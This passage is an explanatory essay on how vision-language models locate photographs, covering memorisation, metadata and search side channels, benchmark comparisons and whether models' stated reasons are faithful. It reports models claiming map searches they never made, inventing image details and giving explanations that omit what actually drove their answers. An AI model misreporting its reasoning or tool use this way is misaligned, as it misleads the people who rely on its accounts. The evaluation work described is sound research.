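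Other examples need little memory of any kind. The Copenhagen photograph includes a bus-stop display showing the street name, "Nørrebrogade", which a model can read in a new photograph and use to identify the street without any other clue. The 66% therefore probably combines reading, inference from general clues and recognition of familiar places, in unknown proportions.

### Comparing new photographs with old ones

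If training on a photograph makes a model much better at locating it, the model should score lower on new photographs than on old ones. Two projects have made this comparison.

The first is IMAGEO-Bench, presented in *From Pixels to Places*. It has two public sets of photographs and one private set that the researchers took themselves. o3 named the right city for 60.8% of the private photographs, 42.0% of the public street scenes and 23.9% of the public pictures of shops, hotels and other places on Google Maps. All ten models tested did best on the private set.

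Training on the public pictures evidently didn't give the models a large enough advantage to outweigh other differences between the sets, but those differences could be substantial. Many of the Google Maps pictures show interiors, and the private pictures come from wherever the researchers live or travel. The size of the private set is also unclear, because the text gives 220 pictures but a table of their features adds up to 270.

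In the second comparison, Anthropic tested more recent models on 6,000 public Flickr photographs and then on pictures from after the models' training cutoff. It reports "a similar distribution of results" but gives no figures. If the two sets were equally difficult, this suggests that having the test pictures in training had little effect on the overall score. It doesn't show how the models located the new pictures, and a few memorised photographs among the 6,000 would barely change the score.

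A stronger design would use two models from the same developer, one with a cutoff before a group of photographs went online and one with a later cutoff. The newer model may be better at everything, so the evaluator would also test both on private photographs of similar difficulty:

effect of publication = (improvement on the published photographs) − (improvement on the private photographs)

Suppose the older model scores 40% on both sets of pictures, and the newer model scores 55% on the published ones and 50% on the private ones. The effect of publication would be 15 − 10 = 5 percentage points. This would include the effect of anything that followed publication, such as copies and discussions of the pictures, as well as training on the originals.

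### Closing the side channels

A new photograph rules out membership but not side channels, and evaluators have to control each of these separately.

Sam Patterson, a highly ranked GeoGuessr player, tested whether o3 relied on metadata in a five-round match against it in April 2025. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, he put false GPS coordinates in the image files, and o3 still found the real locations. Willison (2025) adds that Patterson also told o3 to read the GPS tags. In one case the coordinates were in suburban Bangkok, and o3 rejected them because the scene looked like coffee country in the Andes.

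This shows that o3 didn't depend on metadata in those rounds, but it might still use a correct tag, since nothing in the scene would contradict it. A false tag 20 km from the true location would be a better test than one on another continent. For most tests, removing the metadata is simpler.

The file name can also reveal where a photograph was taken. Even weak models did surprisingly well on one geolocation benchmark because its software was sending them the location in the file name.

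A model may use the user's location or earlier conversations to work out where a photograph was taken. Patterson reports that he gave o3 a photograph taken near his home and it named the exact trailhead. When he asked how, its explanation included the fact that he lived nearby. It also did very well on old holiday pictures from other countries, so his location can't explain all its success. Another user noticed that a related model, o4-mini, began its reasoning about a new picture with a place it had guessed correctly in an earlier conversation.

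An evaluator should keep metadata and clues to the user's location from reaching the model, not just tell the model to ignore them. The prompt Alexander used, described in Astral Codex Ten, told o3 not to rely on metadata or on the user's home town or IP address. A model might not follow that instruction, and the user could not easily tell. It is better to use the API, where the evaluator controls what the model receives, and to start a new conversation for each picture.

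**Web search.** In the Austrian round of Patterson's match, o3 looked up a web address it saw on a vehicle. Patterson thought the search probably mattered, because the website named the town. He thought searching mattered less in the Irish round, and o3 was still very capable in rounds where it didn't search. He based his overall view on about 20 rounds.

o3 narrowly beat Patterson on points. Its guess was better than his in only two of the five rounds, but those two guesses were very accurate. All the scenes came from Street View, so the match is weak evidence about whether o3 had trained on the pictures. Street View also contains clues that personal photographs lack, and a model could have learned to use them. Willison quotes Patterson's explanation that experienced players recognise countries by camera quality, visible faults in the sky or the cars that follow Google's vehicle.

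Di Gisi and colleagues write that with one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked its clues against maps and Street View, but they don't say whether it had access to either. If it did, those results depend partly on information it looked up. Otherwise, the model only described checks that it never made.

Search can also lower a score. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several models with and without search on a benchmark called EarthWhere. When the models had to choose the right country for a panorama that offered few clues, search reduced accuracy slightly on average, and GPT-4o's fell by 13.2%. On more detailed pictures, where the models had to name the street or town, search helped a little. An evaluator studying memorisation should therefore turn search off, and one studying privacy should report both results, since a stalker could use search.

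### Bellingcat's holiday photographs

In June 2025, the investigative journalism group Bellingcat ran a test that people often cite as evidence about unpublished pictures. Bellingcat asked 20 models to locate 25 travel photographs, 500 trials in all, and compared the results with those of Google Lens, a reverse image search. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens and the rest did worse.

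It is not certain that the photographs were unpublished. A newsletter post, *Saturday OSINT Special!*, calls them "unpublished travel photos". GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, which reprints Bellingcat's account of a second test that August, describes them only as Bellingcat's "own holiday photos". But Bellingcat dropped five of the 25 from the second test because it had printed them in its first article, which implies that it considered the other 20 unpublished. Bellingcat doesn't say whether the photographers had posted them on a personal account.

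Dropping the five pictures was sensible, mainly because a model with web search could have found the article, its pictures and the answers as soon as it was published. The newer models were less likely to have seen the article in training, since only two months separated the tests and their training data probably predated it.

In the second test, Bellingcat scored 24 models from 0 to 10 on each photograph. Google's AI Mode came first, ahead of o4-mini-high, the previous winner. AI Mode is a search product, so its lead may be partly due to what it found online. GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high. In one photograph of a city street, o4-mini-high identified the correct street, while GPT-5 Thinking named the wrong country.

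One photograph, of a hotel and a Ferris wheel behind the dunes at Noordwijk, a Dutch seaside town, shows how models can mistake a place for a better-known one. Most of the older models recognised the Netherlands, but many chose Scheveningen, a larger resort that also has a Ferris wheel, though on a pier. Only AI Mode named Noordwijk. If Bellingcat had taken its photograph in Scheveningen, the same wrong answers would have been correct and would have looked like precise recognition.

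In a similar example from Anthropic's Flickr test, the photograph showed a pub in Cape Town. A more famous pub in New Zealand, the Stag's Head, misled two of Anthropic's models. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington and Opus 5 answered Melbourne. A stronger model, Mythos 5, correctly answered Cape Town.

### Whether models do better where people take more photographs

If models remember places from other people's pictures, they should be more accurate where there are more such pictures. Regional differences in accuracy fit this prediction but could have other causes.

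EarthWhere has some of the largest differences. The benchmark includes 310 frames from videos in which people explain how to locate a picture. The 122 frames from YouTube mostly show Europe and America, and the 188 from Bilibili, a Chinese video site, mostly show China. The table gives results, without web search, for the frames that required coordinates.

| Model | YouTube, within 5 km | Bilibili, within 5 km | YouTube, within 200 km | Bilibili, within 200 km |
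|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1% | 23.4% | 86.0% | 53.2% |
| o3 | 70.5% | 17.0% | 84.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5 | 68.4% | 19.2% | 81.1% | 48.9% |
| GLM-4.5V | 36.8% | 8.5% | 70.5% | 51.1% |

The gap is wider for precise answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 58.1% of the YouTube frames within 1 km of the correct location, but only 2.1% of the Bilibili frames, apparently one picture out of 47. We would expect this if the models could infer the region in China but had trained on fewer pictures of the exact spots.

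Qian and colleagues attribute the gap to regional bias in the models. However, GLM-4.5V, which comes from a Chinese company, also did far better on the YouTube frames. The company may have trained it mainly on the same Western web data as other developers, or the Bilibili puzzles may be harder. The videos are also public and reveal the answers, so a model could have trained on the frame and its location together. English-language videos may be more common in training sets, which would produce the same gap even if the models knew both regions equally well.

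Differences between kinds of picture are just as hard to interpret. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4.1 placed 61% of pictures resembling social-media posts within 1 km of their true location, but only 11.6% of random street scenes from around the world within 100 km. They think the composition of the training set probably explains the difference. But about 85% of the social-media-like pictures contain text, which the model could have read.

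IMAGEO-Bench used regressions to relate each model's success to whether the picture was taken indoors or outdoors, what kind of scene it showed, whether the setting was urban or rural, and whether it included a landmark. Nearly all the models did better on outdoor scenes, cities and landmarks. Bharadwaj and colleagues likewise found that all nine of their models did better on urban pictures than on rural ones.

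These results could come from memory of places, since people take more photographs in cities and at landmarks, or from visible clues, since cities also have more signs, shopfronts and distinctive buildings. The regressions can't separate the two explanations because they don't include the number of photographs that people have taken at each place.

Another problem is that the feature labels came from the tested model itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 99.67% of the pictures as containing a landmark, compared with 41.77% for the other models. A model may also be more likely to call a building a landmark because it has recognised it, in which case the label is partly a result of successful identification rather than an explanation for it.

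Comparing a model's accuracy between regions can't separate memorisation from generalisation, even with a perfect count of the training photographs from each region, because both increase with the number of photographs. Suppose a training set contains a million pictures of California and a thousand of Chad. The model will remember more individual places in California. It will also have learned more about Californian road markings, plants and houses, which helps it locate a street that nobody has photographed before.

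The direction of a model's errors can help show whether it recognised a place or estimated the location from general features. On the American pictures from Google Maps, models without clear evidence tended to guess longitudes near the middle of the country. *From Pixels to Places* suggests that vegetation, climate and the angle of the sun reveal how far north a picture was taken, while fewer features reveal how far east. o3's answer for Alexander's house in Michigan fits this pattern. It was about 800 km too far west but only about 290 km too far north. A model that had recognised the place would have got both right. But the United States is also wider than it is tall, which makes east–west errors larger for anyone guessing.

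Models that are equally good at finding the region can also differ in how often they find the exact spot. In the Flickr test, Anthropic found that its own Sonnet 5 and the open model Kimi K3 had almost the same median error, 384 km and 385 km, but Kimi K3 placed 16.7% of the pictures within 1 km and Sonnet 5 placed 9.9%. Kimi K3 may have memorised more places, or it may be better at reading small signs and connecting them with addresses.

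### A protocol for telling places from clues

An evaluator needs to compare places within the same region to separate memory of places from better-learned clues. For example, thousands of visitors may photograph one viewpoint on a coast, while almost nobody photographs a stretch a few kilometres away with the same rock, plants and light. General knowledge of the coast should help equally with both. The following test uses many such pairs.

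1. **Choose the pairs.** Count the public photographs near each place on sites such as Flickr and Mapillary. These counts are only a rough guide to the training set, so the difference should be large, such as thousands of pictures against fewer than five.
2. **Match the visible clues.** Photograph both places on the same day with the same phone, and leave out text, people and famous buildings. Then ask several people who know the region, but not these spots, to locate the pictures. Drop any pair in which one picture is clearly easier for them.
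3. **Keep the pictures new and private.** Take them after the release of every model in the test. Do not publish them or upload them to a service that may train on them until the testing is over.
4. **Close the side channels.** Control metadata, file names, account history and web search as described above.
5. **Ask for a best guess.** Require a place name and coordinates every time, and count refusals separately so that they don't look like wrong answers.
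6. **State the baseline in advance.** Decide what score a guesser could reach without recognising the place.

People often photograph a place because it looks distinctive, but matching the clues in the second step removes many of the most distinctive views. The results would therefore apply to ordinary pictures of popular places, not to postcard views.

The simplest baseline is to give the same answer every time. In a test of locating Twitter users from their posts, Anthropic found that always guessing New York gave a median error of 727 km, compared with 20.1 km for its best model. It also gave the models 185 users' pseudonyms without any posts. A model that had memorised the dataset could have located these users, but none did better than always guessing New York. Di Gisi and colleagues report no such baseline, and they don't say how many of their photographs came from each country. If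 most were from Italy, where the researchers work, a model that always answered "Italy" would have scored well at naming the country.

For the paired test, the baseline should allow for models that identify the region and then name its most famous spot. The quiet places make this possible:

recognition = P(names the popular place, given a picture of it) − P(names the popular place, given a picture of its quiet partner)

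The table shows two invented models that would get the same score in an ordinary test of popular places.

| Model | Names the viewpoint when shown the viewpoint | Names the viewpoint when shown the quiet stretch | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| B | 80% | 10% | 70 points |

Model A recognises the coast and nearly always names the coast's best-known spot, as the models did with Scheveningen. Model B can tell the viewpoint from a similar place nearby. If the two places were well matched, Model B has probably trained on other pictures of the viewpoint, although a detailed written description might also be enough.

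The evaluator should then look at the errors for the quiet places. If Model B also locates these to within a few hundred metres, it may be using clues that the human judges missed, or the counts of pictures there may be too low. If it finds only the right stretch of coast, its precision at the viewpoint probably comes from place-level memorisation.

Bharadwaj and colleagues check whether a model's wrong answer is visually reasonable by finding the five most similar pictures in the dataset and seeing which countries they come from. When a model placed a Malaysian scene in Singapore, all five were from Singapore, but when it placed another in Brazil, none were from Brazil. Reasonable errors at the quiet places would suggest that the model was following visible clues.

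Evaluators can't make up for a shortage of places by taking more pictures of each one, because a model that recognises a viewpoint once will probably recognise it again. If a model correctly identifies 70% of the popular places and 40% of the quiet ones, about 40 places of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a difference between 60% and 50% would take nearly 400 of each.

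## What the model's own explanation shows

People often ask a model how it located a photograph. In the transcript that Astral Codex Ten quotes, o3 based its answer about Piper's beach on tan sand, medium surf, a few low dunes, an American-style kite and the thick grey sky of a Californian winter. These details fit a long stretch of coast, and o3 wrote that the sand matched "many California state-park beaches". If 50 beaches fit the description, someone relying on it alone would pick the right one about once in 50 tries.

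The explanation is too weak to support such an exact answer, but that does not establish that o3 recalled the beach from other pictures. Detailed, expert reasons are not enough to justify trusting a model either. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, without being faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the answer.

### A method less precise than the answer

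Wagen (2025), in *How Does o3 Guess Latitude From Photos?*, noticed that o3 could almost always estimate latitude to within a few degrees. In three examples, it gave ranges between two and five degrees wide, and all three were correct. Wagen worked out a possible method, partly by questioning an AI model. At noon, an object of height *H* casts a shadow of length *S*, and

latitude ≈ 90° − arctan(*H*/*S*) + δ

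Here δ is the sun's declination, which varies between −23.4° and +23.4° over the year. If the shadow is as long as the object is tall, the latitude is 45° at the equinox, but about 22° at the winter solstice and 68° at the summer solstice.

Small errors in measurement matter too. At noon on the equinox, a shadow half as long as the object is tall gives a latitude of about 27°. If the true ratio is 0.4, the latitude is 22°, and if it is 0.6, the latitude is 31°. Narrowing the latitude to a three-degree range would therefore need more accurate measurements than most casual photographs allow.

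Wagen tried the shadow method on a street scene from Phnom Penh, at 11.5° N, and got 22° N, give or take 23°. o3 answered 12–15° N. Wagen thinks o3 understands the method better and does the mathematics properly. But o3 may have recognised South-East Asia from the buildings and plants and given a latitude to fit. In that case, its explanation would mention the shadows even though they contributed little to the answer.

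### Comparing models' reasons with those of champions

*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' explanations with those of human experts. Three champion GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion, wrote 800 explanations for 500 Street View scenes. All three explained the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves. A typical explanation lists features such as road markings, soil and utility poles, along with where each occurs.

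The scoring measures how far two explanations cite the same evidence. A language model compares each statement in the model's explanation with the expert's whole explanation and gives it up to 100 points. The average is the precision. The same comparison in the other direction, from the expert's statements to the model's, gives the recall. The final score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

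An explanation with a precision of 60 and a recall of 40 would score 48. Two explanations get no credit for naming the same country if they cite different kinds of evidence.

Talreja and colleagues also measured how well a language model could explain a location without the image. They gave it the city and country and prompted it to write the reasons an expert might give. This baseline imitates a model that starts with the answer and makes up reasons for it.

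| Source of the explanation | Agreement with experts (F1) | Countries right |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, compared with one another | 56.69 | 90.0–97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.74 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.42 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 42.31 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.19 | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.09 | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.41 | 64.4% |
| Language model told the location, without the image | 18.13 | Given |
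| Expert's explanation of a different scene | 1.90 | – |

Gemini 3 Pro named more countries correctly than GPT-4.1, but its explanations agreed less with the experts'. Qwen3-VL-8B named nearly two-thirds of the countries correctly, but its explanations scored only about four points above the image-free baseline. That comparison slightly favours the baseline, which always had the right location.

The larger models scored more than 20 points above the baseline, so their explanations probably contain details from the picture. This doesn't show that the details led to the answer. A more demanding baseline than the paper's three would give a VLM both the image and the true location, and ask it to justify the location. If those explanations scored as well as ordinary ones, a high score would not be evidence that a model had worked out its answer.

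The language model that scores the explanations isn't given the image either, so an invented detail can earn points if the expert mentioned something similar. Talreja and colleagues tried a scoring model that was given the image, but its scores agreed less well with human grading (a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.69).

### Reasons composed after the answer

Talreja and colleagues observed that, in low-scoring explanations, the models gave a conclusion immediately and justified it afterwards. The researchers found four kinds of error in these justifications.

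| Error | Example | True country |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a widespread feature as unique to one country | Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Germany because of a roadside post with an orange reflector | Czechia |
| Describing something that is not in the picture | Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a distant factory as a sugar plant in Egypt | India |
| Claiming to have used a tool | Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed a village street in Ukraine | Ukraine |
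| Citing something that is true almost anywhere | Llama 3.2 cited a blue sky with white clouds as typical of Victoria, in Australia | Australia |

The models had no access to maps or any other tool, so the search never happened. Piper had evidently seen o3 do something similar, because she warns it in her prompt that it tends to "imagine you checked satellite imagery". In the examples from Ukraine and Australia, the country was right even though the stated reason was false or useless.

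The order of a model's text is weak evidence of the order in which it reasoned. *GeoRC* prompted models to give the location first and the evidence second, which encourages them to justify an answer they have already given. Models such as GPT-5 can also reason at length before writing the text that users see.

One small experiment shows more directly that a feature the model cites may not explain its answer. The researchers shrank a picture from 2,880 by 1,546 pixels to 256 by 256, and Gemma 3's answer changed from North Dakota to Kharkiv in Ukraine. The model cited power lines on poles both times. If the same feature supports both answers, it can't explain why the model chose one over the other.

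*GeoAgent* (2026) reports that models struggle to give up a wrong first guess, even as they move around a scene and see contrary evidence. In rounds that ended with the right city, their guesses moved steadily closer to it, unlike in failed rounds. But part of this difference comes from sorting the rounds by result, since a successful round has to end near the right place.

### Clues that come from the camera

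Expert players also use clues unrelated to the landscape, such as the sky faults and escort cars Patterson described. In the comments Willison quotes, Patterson adds that most countries have pictures from only one or two generations of Google's camera, and that India's are so distinctive that a player can recognise the country from the image quality alone.

Developers can teach these clues to a VLM. The method in *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) trains a model to look for Google's cars and their features, such as a snorkel (a raised air intake), and to consider which roads Street View covers. The prompt has the model identify the car before it considers the surroundings.

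A model that recognises India by the Street View camera used there can be right about an Indian street it never trained on. This counts as generalisation, but the model has learned about the source of the pictures rather than about India. This skill would not help with a phone photograph, so it can't explain o3's answers about Marina or Kala Pattar. It could raise scores in *GeoRC*, where every scene comes from Street View, and readers would not notice it if the model's explanation mentioned only palms and red soil.

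*AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) compared models' accuracy on Street View images of South Korea and on 270 photographs that the researchers took themselves. Some models located fewer of the new photographs to within 1 km, and Gemini's accuracy fell the most. The paper suggests that Gemini may have trained on Street View or be more familiar with it. But most models did better on the new photographs at 0.1 km and 20 km, probably because the text in them was clearer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the camera.

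### Why a good explanation does not exclude recall

A model that recalls a place can also describe it. If o3 had recognised Kala Pattar from other trekkers' pictures, it could still have written a convincing paragraph about high-altitude rock and trodden paths. The description might even have been accurate, since o3 had the image as input.

Models can write such explanations without any image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models about pictures but left the pictures out. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time, sometimes with details such as number plates and locations. The researchers noticed no difference between these descriptions and those written with a real image.

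A small language model trained on the text of questions about chest X-rays, without the images, answered new questions more accurately than radiologists did. It had learned patterns in the questions. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations, and a reader who had only its explanations would have had no reason to suspect that it had never been given an X-ray.

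Training can reduce how often models give answers that are not grounded in the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested ten base models on blank or mismatched images. The models gave ungrounded answers to 45–88% of the questions before the training and 3–18% afterwards. Most of the remaining failures involved a real image of the right kind, but not the one the question was about. A similar failure in geolocation would be an explanation that describes a typical Himalayan trail instead of the one in the photograph. The training also made the models decline some questions about valid images.

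### Why a poor explanation does not prove recall

People also recognise patterns they can't describe. Trevor Rainbolt, a well-known GeoGuessr player, has located pictures that show little more than blue sky. According to Astral Codex Ten, he attributed one such guess to luck but said he could "never explain" another. Clips of his play may show only his best guesses, but experts in many fields have skills they can't put into words.

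An image classifier gives no verbal explanation but may still generalise well. Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, trained a network to tell whether a street scene came from France, India or Japan. It correctly classified 88% of its training images and 87.42% of its test images. Given Feldman's result, this small gap suggests that the network memorised few individual labels, though some test images may have come from the same roads as training images.

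Low agreement between a model's explanation and an expert's does not prove that the model recalled the photograph. The champions' explanations in *GeoRC* scored only 56.69 when compared with one another, although each champion named at least 90% of the countries correctly. A scene usually contains more evidence than anyone lists, so two people can reach the same answer for different good reasons.

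*Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes "right-answer-wrong-logic" cases to models' reliance on memory. Its system builds explanations from a library of geographical skills and reaches a recall of 63.18 on *GeoRC*, close to the experts' average of 65.41. This shows that better access to expert knowledge produces explanations more like an expert's, but not that the other models had recalled their answers.

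### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

To tell whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need to know what influenced the answer. One way is to introduce the influence themselves. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) showed models coloured shapes and asked multiple-choice questions about the colours. They then added marks to the image indicating that a wrong answer was correct.

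On 50 questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without the marks, it chose the wrong answer the marks endorsed 44 times. In 40 of those cases, its explanation never mentioned the marks. For example, it wrote that a purple shape was red, as if reporting what it saw. A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed the marks in only 8 of 48 cases, and its explanation didn't mention them in 2 of those 8.

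When the researchers also added a misleading hint in the text, Qwen2.5-VL followed the hints 49 times out of 50. It now mentioned at least one hint in most cases, but in 35 of the 49 explanations it mentioned only the text hint, not the marks in the image. An explanation can therefore name one influence and omit another. In geolocation, a model might mention a shop sign but not the familiar skyline behind it.

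A second approach is to remove an object from the picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with eight open models and more than 5,000 pairs of pictures that differed by one object. The researchers measured how much removing the object changed the probabilities of the possible answers, and whether the model's explanation mentioned the object. If explanations were faithful, models would mention an object more often when removing it changed the probabilities more.

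The correlation was positive but weak. The table gives averages over the eight models, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Set of questions | Reasons written before the answer | Reasons written after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (general questions about pictures) | 0.200 | 0.303 |
| SNLI-VE (whether a statement fits a picture) | 0.129 | 0.264 |

Surprisingly, for every model on both sets, the reasons matched what had influenced the answer more closely when they were written after it than before it. This may be because a model that describes a picture before answering lists many objects, whether or not they matter. Editing the picture also changed the answers slightly by itself. In a control with one model, redrawing the picture without removing anything had a little over a third of the effect of removing something when the answer came first, and more than half when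 the reasons came first.

Some models also crop or mark parts of the picture as they reason, but these crops and marks may not show where the answer came from. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) tested this by altering the visual and written parts of the reasoning separately. The answers changed considerably when the written part was altered, but hardly at all when the visual part was.

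These experiments used open models and mostly multiple-choice questions, and none tested whether a model's explanation reveals that it recalled a photograph. But they show that researchers have to check a model's stated reason before treating it as the cause of its answer.

### What would make an explanation informative

An explanation is more informative if the model gives its clues before it gives a location. It then can't fit the clues to a location it has already stated, although it may already have recognised the place. Asking for evidence first does not reliably prevent misled answers. A prompt that asked for the visual evidence and any hints increased the number of misled answers in seven of 12 comparisons by Rahimiakbar and colleagues, and reduced it in three.

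A stricter version uses two conversations. In the first, the model describes the photograph without naming any place. In the second, the same model receives only the description and has to name the location. If it names the exact beach from "tan sand, medium surf, grey sky", it doesn't need to recognise the picture, though it may be giving a location it often guesses. If it can only narrow the location to California, its more precise answer from the photograph relied on something the description left out. That could be a memory of the place or a visual clue that is hard to put into words.

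Someone who doesn't know the model's answer should then check that each clue is in the picture. This catches details the model invented, such as factories and road signs. The checker should also ask how many places share the clue, since a blue sky is easy to confirm but doesn't help locate the photograph. Even an accurate and specific clue may depend on memory. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) found that street layout was the most common clue in answers that came within a mile. A layout identifies an exact street only if the model can match it with a map, a description or other pictures.

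The strongest check is to remove the clue the model named and compare the effect on its answer with that of a similar-sized edit elsewhere in the photograph. Durrieu and colleagues made a similar comparison, but they used the network's internal calculations to find the objects that seemed to matter instead of asking it for reasons. Covering those objects reduced accuracy more than covering random areas of similar size.

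If removing a feature doesn't change the answer, the model's explanation may still have been partly true. When Xu and colleagues removed the Tiffany shopfront from the Ohio street scene, the model gave the same answer but cited other features. It might have used those features all along, or found new reasons for naming a place it had already recognised.

Alexander's river picture provides a small test of this kind. o3's explanation for ranking the Mekong low was that upstream dams trap silt and had recently turned the lower river from brown to blue-green. If that was the real reason, adding that the picture was from 2008 should have raised the Mekong's ranking, and o3 did then rank it first. With only one run of each version, the change could be chance, but the explanation did imply a testable prediction.
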